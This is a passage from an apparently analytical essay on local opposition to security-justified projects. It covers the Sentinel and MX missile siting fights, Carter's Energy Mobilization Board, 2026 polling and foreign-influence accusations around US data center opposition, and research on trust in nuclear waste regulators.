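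The Army Corps of Engineers began test drilling at five possible sites in the Chicago area, one of them inside the village of Westchester. Selk (1969) reports in *Sentinel in the Backyard* that a physicist at the nearby Argonne National Laboratory noticed the drilling and alerted the Chicago press. As in the dispute over the Fermi reactor, residents depended on an expert who was willing to talk.

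Protests followed in Boston, Chicago and Seattle. On January 29, 1969, the Army held a community meeting in Boston where opponents could speak, but by then Congress had approved the purchase of land and the Army was taking construction bids. According to nuclearabms.info, an enthusiast's history of the system, the meeting prompted Senator Edward Kennedy to write to Melvin Laird, the new defense secretary. Sidney Yates, a congressman from Illinois, told a U.S. House hearing that year about "significant protest" in Chicago, Detroit, Seattle and Los Angeles.

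In February 1969 Laird stopped the land purchases and construction while the new Nixon administration reviewed the program. The next month President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would mainly defend American missiles in thinly populated states instead of cities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that a revised plan with sites "further removed from cities" would require an investment of $5.8 billion, against $6.0 billion for Sentinel. Moving away from the suburbs therefore added nothing to the estimated investment, although the comparison is loose because the revised plan also had fewer sites.

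It is hard to say how much the protesters influenced the change. A new administration saw the threat differently, and the Vietnam War had made military spending unpopular. But suburban opposition is the most likely reason for moving the sites to less populated areas. Some people there objected too, and several hundred met in Fargo, North Dakota, to condemn the new plan. Other missiles had met little resistance in such areas, and the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* describes the silos under South Dakota's farmland as largely unnoticed.

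The suburbs got what they wanted, but the Army took on no new duty to consult the next community it chose. No law like the two-hearing rule for highways followed.

### MX: the nuclear sponge

The MX was a new missile with ten warheads, and Air Force planners feared that Soviet missiles had become accurate enough to destroy it in its silo. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to hide 200 of them among 4,600 concrete shelters in the deserts of Utah and Nevada. Trucks would move each missile among 23 shelters, sometimes only pretending to carry it, so that Soviet planners could not tell which shelter was occupied. To destroy one missile and its ten warheads, they would have to hit all 23 shelters and use 23 warheads of their own, which the Air Force called an "adverse exchange ratio" for the attacker, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *No MX or pro-MX?*.

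The plan was meant to protect the country by giving Soviet planners 4,600 targets in Utah and Nevada. Defense theorists called the region a "nuclear sponge", according to an article published by the American Historical Association. In an interview with the broadcaster WGBH, one opponent recalled that people there understood that if deterrence failed, a rural area that had not mattered to Soviet planners would become their chief target.

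Construction would have been disruptive even without a war. Time's *Mormon leaders protest* described a $56 billion project with 9,000 miles of roads, spread over an area about the size of New Jersey. Other estimates of the new roads ran to 12,000 miles. According to the History News Network repost of the same historians' article, the project would have used up to 100 billion gallons of water in one of the driest parts of the country. Bradley's *The MX Missile Project*, in a history of Beaver County, Utah, reports that estimates of the incoming workforce ranged from 12,000 to 105,000, which gave the county little basis for planning schools and sewers.

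Local politicians at first welcomed the jobs the MX missile project would bring, according to a reference article from EBSCO. Deseret News' *How the MX missile fits into the U.S. defense strategy* (1980) reports that an Air Force general, Kelly Burke, called the project "absolutely necessary for national defense" and that Utah's governor, Scott Matheson, called it the most important policy decision in the state's history. Utah set up an office to judge the project's effects for itself, and the Utah State Archives hold the reports, letters and maps its staff collected.

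Residents had more formal opportunities to speak than people in the Sentinel suburbs had. An environmental review law in effect since 1970 applied to the Air Force, which in March 1980 was finishing its third environmental impact statement and planning a final one. The U.S. Senate held hearings that year, and the senator who opened them promised to "let both sides state their case".

The opponents of the MX missile system were an unusual group. Western Shoshone people claimed much of the land under an 1863 treaty. Many ranchers belonged to the Sagebrush Rebellion, a movement that wanted Washington to give up control of western land. *Citizen Activists Derail MX Missile System* (van Frank, 2012) also lists peace and environmental groups, religious leaders and downwinders, people who had lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada that the government had said were safe.

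On May 5, 1981, the leaders of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, to which most people in Utah belonged, expressed "grave concern" about concentrating the missiles in the two states. According to Deseret News' *Scrapbook of the 20th Century*, they warned that doing so might invite a first strike that would nearly annihilate the western valleys and spread fallout far beyond them. President Reagan dropped the shelters that October. Studies of them stopped then too, according to *MX Missile, Shelter, Launch Methods Undergo Testing*, an Energy Department history.

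It is unclear what led to the cancellation. Reagan had not chosen the plan and had campaigned against Carter's defense policy. One of his closest friends, Nevada senator Paul Laxalt, criticized the plan. Van Frank writes that public opinion had been moving steadily against the missile and treats the church's statement as the final blow. FAIR's *What was the MX Missile System?* says that support for the project was very high until church leaders spoke. The accounts differ on whether the church changed people's minds or mostly confirmed them. Each writer has some reason to favor one version, since van Frank is writing about citizen activists and FAIR, which defends the church, is writing about its leaders.

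The Air Force later put 50 of the missiles in existing silos in Wyoming, so the opponents stopped the proposed location and basing method but not the missile itself.

### The Energy Mobilization Board

Of the four, Carter's Energy Mobilization Board most resembles the measures that officials now defend by citing the AI race, because it was meant to speed up projects in general rather than advance a particular one. In July 1979, with drivers queuing for gasoline after the Iranian revolution, Carter asked Congress for a board that he likened to the War Production Board of the Second World War. It would select important non-nuclear energy projects and push them past "redtape". Voteview's *Key Vote 96th Congress > House > Vote 1014* records the bill's stated purpose as reducing the threat of economic disruption from oil supply interruptions.

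Members of Congress disagreed about which obstacles the Energy Mobilization Board should be allowed to remove. A deadline would make an agency decide sooner. Waiving a procedural rule might let a project skip a hearing or a form, while waiving a substantive one could let a refinery release more pollution than the law allowed. In 1979 Representative Morris Udall of Arizona offered a version that permitted only procedural waivers, and the House rejected it by 215 votes to 192, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Energy Mobilization Board I* (1979). The House then passed a stronger bill, and negotiators from the two chambers worked out a compromise.

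The White House's *Energy Mobilization Board Legislation* praises the compromise bill's provisions to combine lawsuits and so prevent years of delay, to streamline procedures, and to exempt critical projects from rules adopted after the projects began, known as a "grandfather" clause. Environmental groups considered the bill dangerous. The League of Conservation Voters' *Energy Mobilization Board* (1980) says the compromise would have let the board override federal, state and local laws on health, safety and the environment, and accuses it of riding "roughshod" over local citizens and governments. The League was campaigning against the bill, and its description leaves out the limits that negotiators had placed on waivers, including a role for the president and Congress.

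On June 27, 1980, the House voted 232 to 131 to send the compromise back to the negotiators, which killed it. Republicans held fewer than 160 seats, so more than 70 members of Carter's party must have voted against his bill.

The bill offended two groups that agreed on little else. Many Democrats objected because the board might waive environmental laws they had spent the previous decade writing. Conservatives, most of them Republicans, wanted more domestic energy and fewer regulations, but they disliked the idea of a new federal body that could overrule a state legislature. A board strong enough to override a state's pollution rules could also override its water rights. With an election four months away, Republicans also had little reason to give Carter a victory.

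Those objections prevailed even during a real emergency. Americans had waited in line for fuel, and a hostage crisis in Iran was in the news every night. Members could take the threat seriously and still doubt that the proposed powers fitted it, or that Washington should hold them. A similar mix of supporters backed the Senate's 2025 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws.

### Protest, procedure and trust

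The MX case shows how people can oppose a project without distrusting the agency behind it. A rancher could fear becoming a target because she believed the Air Force's own explanation that an attacker would need to hit every shelter. Some opponents surely did distrust the Air Force, and the downwinders had good reason to distrust any official who promised that the desert was safe, but their presence in the coalition does not show how many others felt the same way. The Energy Mobilization Board differs because it never existed and so had no record to distrust. Its opponents were refusing to give it power in the first place.

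The highway case comes closest to showing a loss of belief in an institution. Turner complained that opponents no longer accepted a final decision as final, which describes a loss of legitimacy. But this is one frustrated official's observation, and people may have kept fighting mainly because new laws and sympathetic officials had made it worthwhile. Arcadi quotes a judgment from the period that the "nation's faith" in the Interstates had been "painfully shattered", but that judgment does not measure public trust.

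Nobody seems to have surveyed the same people, or even the same city, about the same agency before and after any of the four disputes. The evidence consists of protests, lawsuits and cancelled routes for the Interstates, meetings and letters for Sentinel, and votes for the energy board. In Utah, the dispute about public opinion concerns support for the missile, not confidence in the Air Force. The cases therefore show that security projects can provoke intense local resistance, but not whether they lowered trust.

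These cases are more informative about procedure. Only the highway revolts left the public with new rights, and those rights worked even for people who did not trust the engineers at all. A Memphis resident could ask a judge to review the records behind the secretary's decision, so she did not have to decide whether he was honest. Hearings, public records and the right to sue can partly substitute for trust, and they matter most to people who have the least of it. When an agency shortens a review because the matter is urgent, it asks people to take its word on something they could previously check.

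It is unclear whether such rights also rebuild trust. Trust in Washington kept falling in the years that brought the second highway hearing, the environmental review law and the Overton Park ruling, but a national survey question would barely reflect any trust gained from a better hearing on a road in Baltimore.

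## Data center opposition and the charge of foreign influence

Opposition to data centers became a national majority in less than a year, whereas the freeway revolts took most of a decade to spread from San Francisco to several dozen cities. In August 2025, the energy and climate news site Heatmap found that 44% of voters supported data centers and 42% opposed them (Brookings, 2026). By May 2026, support for a nearby data center had fallen to 21% and opposition had reached 71% (Masley, 2026, *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*).

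Other pollsters who repeated their own questions also found large shifts. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) compares Pew surveys from January and August. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) compares surveys that ended in March and July. The Spokesman-Review reports on voters in Virginia, home to the cluster of facilities known as Data Center Alley.

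| Pollster and question | Earlier result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heatmap: a data center nearby | 44% for, 42% against (August 2025) | 21% for, 71% against (May 2026) |
| Annenberg: new data centers in the area | 21% for, 49% against (February–March 2026) | 14% for, 61% against (June–July 2026) |
| Pew: effect on quality of life nearby | 30% "mostly bad" (January 2026) | 49% "mostly bad" (August 2026) |
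| Pew: effect on home energy costs | 38% "mostly bad" (January 2026) | 50% "mostly bad" (August 2026) |
| Virginia voters: comfortable with one in their community | 69% (2023) | 35% (2026) |

The polls differ more on how many people oppose data centers than on whether opponents outnumber supporters. Gallup found 71% opposed, including 48% strongly opposed. *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, found opponents short of a majority. A quarter of Annenberg's respondents neither supported nor opposed a local data center. Among people who took a side, the share opposed was similar across two polls, at about 81% in Annenberg's summer survey and 77% in Heatmap's May poll.

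Opposition has also stopped projects. By May 2026, researchers at Caltech had counted more than 50 county bans and at least 88 cancelled projects since 2021. Over the summer New York and Texas paused permits for large data centers, and by November *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) put the number of bans nationwide in the hundreds. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that a project facing local opposition has roughly a 50% chance of being cancelled.

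Estimates of the money involved vary widely, even within the University of Virginia. In October the UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) put blocked or stalled projects at more than $100 billion. Less than three weeks later, Cole's article about the same institute's research gave an estimate of $68 billion. Opposition had not fallen by a third in that time, so the two counts probably cover different periods or define a stalled project differently. Data Center Watch, a tracker cited by Tom's Hardware, recorded 48 projects blocked or delayed in 2025 alone, worth roughly $156 billion, which supports the higher Virginia figure as a running total. But all of these totals combine blocked projects with delayed ones, and developers may still spend the money on a delayed project.

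Procedure matters a great deal in the largest of these fights. In December 2023, the outgoing board of supervisors in Prince William County, Virginia, approved a large project by the companies QTS and Compass after a 27-hour public meeting. A homeowners' association and a battlefield preservation group sued, arguing that the county had not advertised the hearing as the law required. A judge voided the approval in August 2025, an appeals court agreed in March 2026, and the county then gave up the case. The neighbors won, as the opponents of the Memphis highway had, because a judge could check whether officials had followed a written rule.

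### The Virginia experiment

Polls about data centers alone can show that people dislike them, but not whether people dislike them more than other large facilities. To test this, the National Security Institute asked a politically representative sample of 809 adults how they would feel about a facility within 10 miles of home. Each person judged only one facility, chosen at random from a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant and a landfill. Because the choice was random, differences between the groups reflect the facilities.

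People liked warehouses most and landfills least. Data centers ranked third, behind nuclear plants, which have been hard to site for decades. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar gap in Gallup's polling, where 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area.

The researchers also asked how much each facility would benefit the respondent, the neighborhood, the town, the state and the country. Data centers were the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home. People thought they would help the country almost as much as nuclear plants would, but ranked them last of the four facilities for benefits to the town. Expected local benefits explained much of why people would accept a facility or not, but not all of it, because people liked landfills even less than data centers while expecting more local benefit from them.

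Jobs account for much of the difference. One in three people who judged a warehouse mentioned jobs without prompting, always favorably. Among people who judged a data center, 15% mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those were skeptical. Each group had about 200 people, so that fifth is only about six people, and the low number of mentions matters more than the skepticism.

The experiment also measured something close to distrust by asking respondents to rate whether the company behind the facility would break promises, alter facts to get its way and hurt the community to get ahead. Respondents saw data center developers as the most opportunistic of the four and warehouse builders as the least, even though people associate warehouses with Amazon. A link to a technology giant is therefore not enough to make a building unpopular.

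The institute lists distrust of the federal government among the drivers of the opposition, along with distrust of developers and Big Tech. This is the closest evidence in the research for a link between the data center fights and trust in the institutions that oversee AI, but it is weaker than the evidence from the comparison of facilities. The researchers could assign facilities at random but not people's opinions of the federal government, so party affiliation could explain much of the link, as it could in the survey on worry about China.

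Researchers also disagree about what drives the opposition. The institute concludes that people who judge a data center are really judging the AI industry. *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (Kutner, 2026) quotes institute researcher Maura Austin as saying that "people are channeling that resistance into data centers". Milltown's poll fits this view, since only 8% of opponents lived near a data center (Bove, 2026). But Third Way, a center-left think tank, traced the opposition in a focus group of 100 swing voters less to AI than to anger at large corporations and government.

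Annenberg's results favor Third Way on this point. Between spring and summer, the share of Americans who expected AI to harm the country did not change significantly, while opposition to local data centers rose 12 points. Heavy AI users were much more hopeful about the technology than people who never used it, but 60% of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of nonusers. Apparently, people can like the tools and still distrust the companies that build them.

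### Whether the race argument adds to the opposition

The race argument is about benefits to the country, and the Virginia experiment suggests that most people already believe data centers bring some. A governor who tells a county meeting that America must beat China is answering a doubt that few people in the room have, since their doubts are about the county.

The reasons opponents give are mostly local too. In the UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a June survey of more than 3,200 adults, opponents' most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment", and Republicans and Democrats used much the same vocabulary. The survey also asked people who did not already support a data center what one-time tax rebate would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% said it would take more than $1 million. Answers to a hypothetical offer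 are a poor guide to what people would actually accept, but these suggest that many opponents want a better deal and that a minority want no data center on any terms.

Some supporters of data centers have reached a similar view. The Daily Wire's *Why Silicon Valley's Data Center Message Is All Wrong*, a conservative opinion article, argues that the national security case deserves attention only after a developer has met local hiring targets and water limits. Mike Noble, the pollster behind the June survey in which 29% chose competing with China, blamed poor messaging, according to The Center Square. Most of Third Way's participants found the congressional testimony of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, unpersuasive, and one explained that "he's selling his own medicine".

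The case that the race argument itself creates opposition is weaker. Politicians and companies had been making the argument since 2018, but the big swing in opinion came in 2025 and 2026, when far more people were hearing about proposed sites and rising bills. Opponents could still hold the argument partly responsible for two things they resent, the speed of construction and the president's association with Silicon Valley billionaires. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Brookings, 64% said it was not a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate, which is what the race argument is used to justify. Darrell West of Brookings told Spotlight PA that people "don't trust Trump on environmental issues, period", and attributed part of the backlash to Trump's frequent meetings with the billionaires.

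The race argument has failed to overcome the opposition, and it may have added some distrust by justifying haste, but nobody has measured how much. Some advocates of building more have drawn a different conclusion from its failure. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) quotes ITIF's Daniel Castro comparing data centers to the highways that made the automobile useful. The comparison is a good one, but highways also had opponents, whose complaints were often fair. The National Security Institute goes further and describes public opinion as a "critical resource" for American dominance in AI, alongside land, water and electricity. Describing public support this way can make neighbors who withhold it look like a security problem.

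### Opponents as instruments of China

In May 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the new wave of opposition to data centers was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money", meaning political spending from hidden donors. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026), an NPR report, describes the same idea spreading among technology investors. In securitization theory, this is a second securitizing move, because it extends the threat from a rival's lead in AI to include Americans who oppose data centers.

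The most specific accusation came from Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who is investing in Stratos, a Utah data center planned at about twice the size of Manhattan. O'Leary said that an analysis of internet addresses had found "two cells" in Utah working for the Chinese government, and named employees of a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a political consultancy, Elevate Strategies. Both organizations denied the accusation. O'Leary had spoken of millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party, but NPR found that the nonprofit's revenue in 2024 was about $200,000, in line with the previous decade. Some of the people O'Leary named no longer worked there.

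Hoodline (2026) reports that on June 4 Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two colleagues asked FBI Director Kash Patel and the heads of the president's science council to brief them by June 18 on the alleged foreign influence. One of the council's heads, David Sacks, regularly hosts the podcast on which investors had been airing the theory. According to Gizmodo, the lawmakers wrote of evidence that "strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns". TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, welcomed the request.

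The requests grew more severe over the following months. *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid* (Nomani, 2026) reports that Senator Tom Cotton wanted the Justice Department to investigate a campaign allegedly funded by Neville Roy Singham, a Marxist businessman based in Shanghai. In July other Republicans made a similar request to the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, according to *Blanche urged to investigate alleged foreign influence in fight against data centers* (Mizell, 2026). In September Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, who chair two House committees, asked the Internal Revenue Service to examine whether certain groups had broken the terms of their tax exemption by "peddling disinformation campaigns against U.S. data center construction", according to a summary of their letter by ICNL, a legal center for nonprofits.

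This demand is more serious than a request for a briefing, because losing a tax exemption can ruin a charity. Smith told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that investigators had "tracked down Chinese money" in the groups organizing protests. A Treasury spokesperson replied only in general terms, saying tax-exempt status did not shield foreign influence.

No agency seems to have published a finding by early December 2026, almost six months after the June deadline, though officials may have briefed lawmakers in private. On December 3, Rep. Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, was still asking the Justice Department to look for Chinese links, this time behind the campaign against a $5 billion project in Maryland (Zimmermann, 2026, *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links*).

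### How good the evidence is

Chinese interference did happen. In June OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT the previous winter to write posts against data centers. The operators posed as Americans and focused on rising electricity bills. OpenAI thought a private Chinese firm ran the accounts for provincial governments. *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* (Owen, 2026), a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, adds that Chinese operators made comic strips about data center overlords robbing residents and tried to pass them off as a Maryland news outlet's work.

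Owen argues more broadly that China has a motive to oppose American data centers, because slower construction would help it catch up. He adds that Beijing subsidizes its own data centers while its state media criticize American ones. He cites a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, on Singham's funding of groups that campaign against data centers. A July letter to the Justice Department, published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026), cited the same report and foreign-linked money passing through nonprofits.

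Masley reviewed the claims of foreign influence in August and found most of them weaker than they first appeared. He did find ineffective bot accounts, hostile coverage in Chinese state media, and a billionaire funding fringe groups that had recently added data centers to their causes. He accepts that such groups helped block a project in one or two places, but alongside many angry locals. Masley describes himself as pro-market and regrets his generation's anti-building mood, so evidence that Beijing was behind the backlash would have suited his views.

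NPR and OpenAI support him on the central point. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, said that "the debate existed already" and that he saw no sign the operation had succeeded. Even Owen claims only that Chinese propaganda may make the American build-out more costly, not that it will stop it. Both sides think that Chinese actors tried to stir up opposition, but they disagree over whether the attempt mattered enough to treat opponents as suspects.

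The size and timing of the backlash make a large Chinese effect unlikely. Opposition rose another 12 points between March and July, after the winter when the banned accounts were active, though other accounts may have continued. The movement is also too broad for the groups Owen names to explain, because it includes many Republicans, few of whom take their politics from a Marxist in Shanghai. Annenberg found that 54% of Republicans opposed a local data center. *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026) reports that Republicans lead 55% of the opposition.

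The American Energy Institute, in a report cited by The Center Square, says that foreign billionaires have given at least $39 million to the movement against data centers. This does not settle whether foreign influence is behind the opposition, because a foreign donor is not necessarily an agent of China and a national environmental group may spend a grant on many things. Even if the figure is accurate, it is less than half of what Meta reportedly spent on the American Edge Project's campaign against regulation. It is still fair to investigate secret foreign funding of American politics, but investigators can ask who paid a particular group without assuming anything about the thousands of people who signed a petition.

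### What the charge does to trust

No pollster seems to have asked whether the accusation changed anyone's trust in a county board, a regulator or the FBI. The only available evidence is how the accused groups and activists reacted. The staff of Alliance for a Better Utah laughed, then made a fundraising video about the accusation. A Philadelphia Inquirer opinion column (2026) quotes Karen Feridun, founder of a Pennsylvania opposition group: "The more they try to silence us, the louder we’ll get." Law enforcement had watched her earlier campaign against gas drilling, so she already had reason to be suspicious. Activists are not typical residents, so these reactions don't show what undecided residents think.

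The charge is awkward for the politicians who make it, because many opponents are their own voters. E&E News' *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* reports that two counties in Guthrie's Kentucky district have passed one-year moratoriums and that a third voted down a project after 3,000 people signed a petition. Guthrie has said it is fair to have concerns, but in a statement with the June letter he also said Americans deserved to know who was funding "the disinformation campaign". People who signed the petition may reasonably wonder whether he sees their concerns as fair or as a product of that campaign.

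Suggesting that China prompted a resident's objection to a data center could damage her trust in officials in a way that the race argument alone would not. When officials tell her that the country needs the project, they are asking for a sacrifice, which she can refuse. If they blame China instead, they are no longer answering her objection, and they imply that they need not find out what her interests are, let alone care about them. The accusation may also make real interference harder to fight, because residents who have heard a false charge against their neighbors will have less reason to believe a true one about a network of fake accounts.

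Republicans have made similar charges against environmental groups for years, according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*, and the groups have repeatedly denied wrongdoing. An older case is a more useful precedent because the FBI published its findings.

### The nuclear freeze

In the early 1980s a mass movement called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposed freeze drew support from churches, town meetings and hundreds of thousands of demonstrators in New York. President Ronald Reagan opposed it because he thought it would lock in a Soviet advantage. In October 1982 he told an audience in Ohio that people "who want the weakening of America" had inspired the movement and were manipulating its sincere supporters. At a press conference in November he said there was no question that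 foreign agents had helped instigate it.

Reagan had reason to be suspicious, as the critics of data center opponents do now. The Soviet Union wanted the American build-up to stop, and it worked through the Communist Party in the United States and friendly peace groups. An FBI report released in March 1983 concluded that the Soviet Union had tried to influence the movement but did not dominate it or directly control or manipulate it.

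The charge did not stop the movement, though it may have cost the freeze campaign some support. A month after the Ohio speech, voters in eight of the nine states with a freeze question on the ballot approved it. The House of Representatives, which had narrowly rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982, passed one in May 1983, although the Senate did not. The charge also did Reagan no obvious harm, since he won 49 states in 1984.

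The FBI's report was valuable because it separated two questions that Reagan had treated as one, whether a rival had tried to interfere and whether the rival was in charge. It was also believable because the director, William Webster, had been appointed by Reagan's predecessor, and the finding was not the one Reagan had wanted. The same two questions are open about data centers in 2026, though the public evidence already gives a fair answer to the first. But Trump appointed the FBI's present director and champions the data centers. A published finding that cleared most of the opponents would therefore be credible to them, while a finding against them would need to include its evidence.

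## Why distrust passes to the next regulator

After the breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed reactors, and from 1977 the Department of Energy ran the weapons plants and managed the radioactive waste. By the late 1980s, many people who had distrusted the AEC also distrusted both successors. Psychologists who studied the dispute over nuclear waste tried to explain why.

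### How people weigh good and bad news

The best-known explanation is the psychologist Paul Slovic's asymmetry principle, that trust is easier to lose than to gain. For *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993), he gave 103 college students 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant and asked whether each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and by how much. According to his record of the survey, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998), the students treated each item as though it were the only news they had.

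Slovic originally reported only how many students chose the most extreme rating, which could have exaggerated the difference between the effects of bad and good news. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) averaged all the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. On average, bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points and good news raised it by 3.07.

The most damaging item was that the plant had falsified its records, followed by news of employees drunk on the job. The most reassuring was that a local board had the authority to close the plant. Ordinary good management counted for little. Of the 26 good items, a year without problems ranked 23rd and operating according to regulations ranked 25th, just ahead of giving to local charities. A serious accident lowered trust even when the staff brought it under control, and so did an accident at a plant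 in another state, which the managers had nothing to do with.

Slovic gave several reasons for the asymmetry. Bad events are easier to notice, because an accident or a lie happens on a particular day, while nobody reports that a plant ran safely again. People also tend to find bad news more believable. In an experiment that Eiser and White describe, people trusted a message that a food coloring was harmful more than one that it was safe. Distrust also tends to last, because people avoid those they distrust and so miss the contact that might change their minds. Slovic, Layman and Flynn (1991), in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Nuclear Waste*, give the example of an accountant who steals once, which is enough to convince a client that the accountant is dishonest. A hundred honest acts afterwards would probably do little to repair the damage.

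The students rated an imaginary plant in one sitting. Their answers are good evidence of how strongly people expect to react to news, but they can't show how long the reaction lasts.

### What people believe beforehand

Nuclear power was already unpopular when Slovic ran his survey, so bad news may have weighed more because it matched what the students believed. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) tested this by surveying 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, which many British people disliked. Bad news again had more effect than good news, but people's prior beliefs also affected how much weight they gave to each.

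Eiser and White tested the idea more directly. They described six good and six bad events and set them in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news affected trust more than good news in the nuclear industry, but good news affected it more in the pharmaceutical industry. They found a similar reversal with food additives, where good news outweighed bad when the additive was a vitamin.

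The asymmetry is therefore not a general law, but prior attitudes don't fully explain it either. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which both the kind of news and people's initial trust made a difference. Eiser and White add that if one mistake always destroyed trust, no institution would still be trusted.

Prior attitudes can persist even after a disaster. Eiser surveyed people living about ten miles from a nuclear plant shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl accident and again afterwards. Their opposition to nuclear power grew only modestly, and their earlier answers still predicted their later ones well.

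These findings suggest that news about a regulator can further divide a public that already disagrees about whether to trust it. If the regulator fines a plant for a safety violation, people who trust it may see a vigilant inspector, while people who distrust it may see proof that the plant was unsafe all along. A successor agency has a new name and perhaps new leaders, but it faces the same public, including everyone who had made up their minds about its predecessor.

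A regulator can still build trust, because some kinds of good news raise it more than others. In another of Eiser and White's experiments, participants rated changes in their trust in nuclear managers on a scale of up to three points. A single good event raised trust by 0.83, about half as much as a single bad event lowered it (1.55). But a good policy raised trust by 1.69, about as much as a bad policy lowered it (1.68). A policy covers many future decisions, so people learn more from it about how an organization will behave than from one success.

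### Nevada and the waste repository

The search for a place to bury nuclear waste was the hardest test of whether the Energy Department could escape its past. In 1982 Congress passed a law meant to reassure people who did not trust the department. The law required the department to compare several sites and called for a second repository so that one region would not carry the whole burden. The chosen state could object, but Congress could override the objection. In 1985 President Reagan decided that the repository should also take waste from the weapons program.

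The government soon abandoned its promises. Politicians and residents of 17 states obstructed the search for the second site, and the department suspended it in 1986. The next year Congress told the department to study only one site, Yucca Mountain, which lies beside the Nevada Test Site, where the AEC had exploded its bombs.

In a 1989 survey, 69% of Nevadans said they would vote against the repository and 14% said they would vote for it. By March 1991 opposition had reached 80%. Nearly three in four thought the state should keep fighting even if that meant giving up federal benefits. Slovic and colleagues also found that opposition varied sharply with trust in the Energy Department. They asked whether people agreed that the department could be trusted to disclose accidents and serious problems promptly and fully:

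| Could the department be trusted to disclose problems? | Would vote against the repository |
| --- | --- |
| Disagreed | About 85–90% |
| Somewhat agreed | 65% |
| Strongly agreed | 33% |

Few people were in the last group. In a national survey that asked the same question about disclosure, 68% disagreed.

*Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) used a survey of 1,001 Nevadans and found that their willingness to accept the repository depended mainly on how serious they thought the danger was to future generations and on whether they trusted the department to manage it. The paper compared this explanation, based on perceived risk, with economists' expectation that enough jobs and payments would win people over.

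Flynn, Mertz and colleagues (1991), in *A Structural Model Analysis of Public Opposition*, tried to work out how trust, risk and opposition fitted together. They used covariance structure analysis, which works in three steps:

1. The researchers choose the ideas they want to relate and measure each one with survey questions. Here the ideas were trust in the repository's managers, perceived risk, expected economic gains, expected damage to Nevada's image and tourism, and opposition.
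2. They draw arrows between the ideas to represent which ones they think influence which others.
3. A computer estimates how strong each arrow must be to reproduce the pattern of correlations in the survey. If no set of strengths comes close, the researchers reject the diagram.

The published version, *Trust as a Determinant of Opposition to a High‐Level Radioactive Waste Repository* (Flynn, Burns and colleagues, 1992), found that the strongest chain ran from trust to perceived risk to opposition. People who distrusted the managers saw more danger, and people who saw more danger opposed the repository, partly because they expected it to frighten tourists away. Expected economic gains had no significant role.

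The weak point of this method is the direction of the arrows. The survey took place at one time, so a good fit shows that the diagram is compatible with the answers, not that trust came first. A person who is frightened of nuclear waste may come to distrust whoever wants to bring it to her state. Eiser and White acknowledge that the influence may run in this direction in studies of trust generally.

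Nevada's government, which opposed the repository, also had a stake in the results. Its Nuclear Waste Project Office commissioned the model with money from an Energy Department grant. Researchers for the National Academies note that the office funded much of the in-depth American research on public attitudes to nuclear waste in those years. The state benefited from a finding that opposition was a reasonable response to an untrustworthy department. But the department's own advisers, who had no such interest, reached much the same conclusion.

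Slovic and colleagues gave several reasons for the public's dread of nuclear waste, including the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and decades of mishandled waste at the weapons plants. The Energy Department had inherited leaks at those plants that were projected to cost more than $150 billion to clean up. Slovic's team expected the recent news of Hanford's radiation releases to undermine trust further, but they thought the wider problem of trust came from the adversarial way Americans manage risk. Asked for the first thing that came to mind about an underground waste repository, people most often said "dangerous", "danger", "death" and "pollution". Of 10,000 answers, 232 concerned war, weapons or the military, and only 37 were "safe".

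Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, complicates the link to the weapons program. Its residents had lived near the test site for decades, and many had worked there or knew someone who had. In the 1989 survey they opposed the repository by only 43% to 37%, and they rated the risks lower than other Nevadans did. Experience of the weapons program evidently did not turn everyone against the department. Many people in Nye County knew the program through their jobs and colleagues they trusted, while people in Las Vegas knew it mostly from the news.

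### The department examines itself

In April 1991, Energy Secretary James Watkins asked a panel of outsiders how the department could earn trust in its handling of nuclear waste. Over 27 months, the panel heard from nearly 100 officials and campaigners. Its final report, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Earning Public Trust and Confidence* (1993), concluded that distrust was widespread and "not irrational". The panel rejected the idea that opponents merely wanted the waste to go somewhere else.

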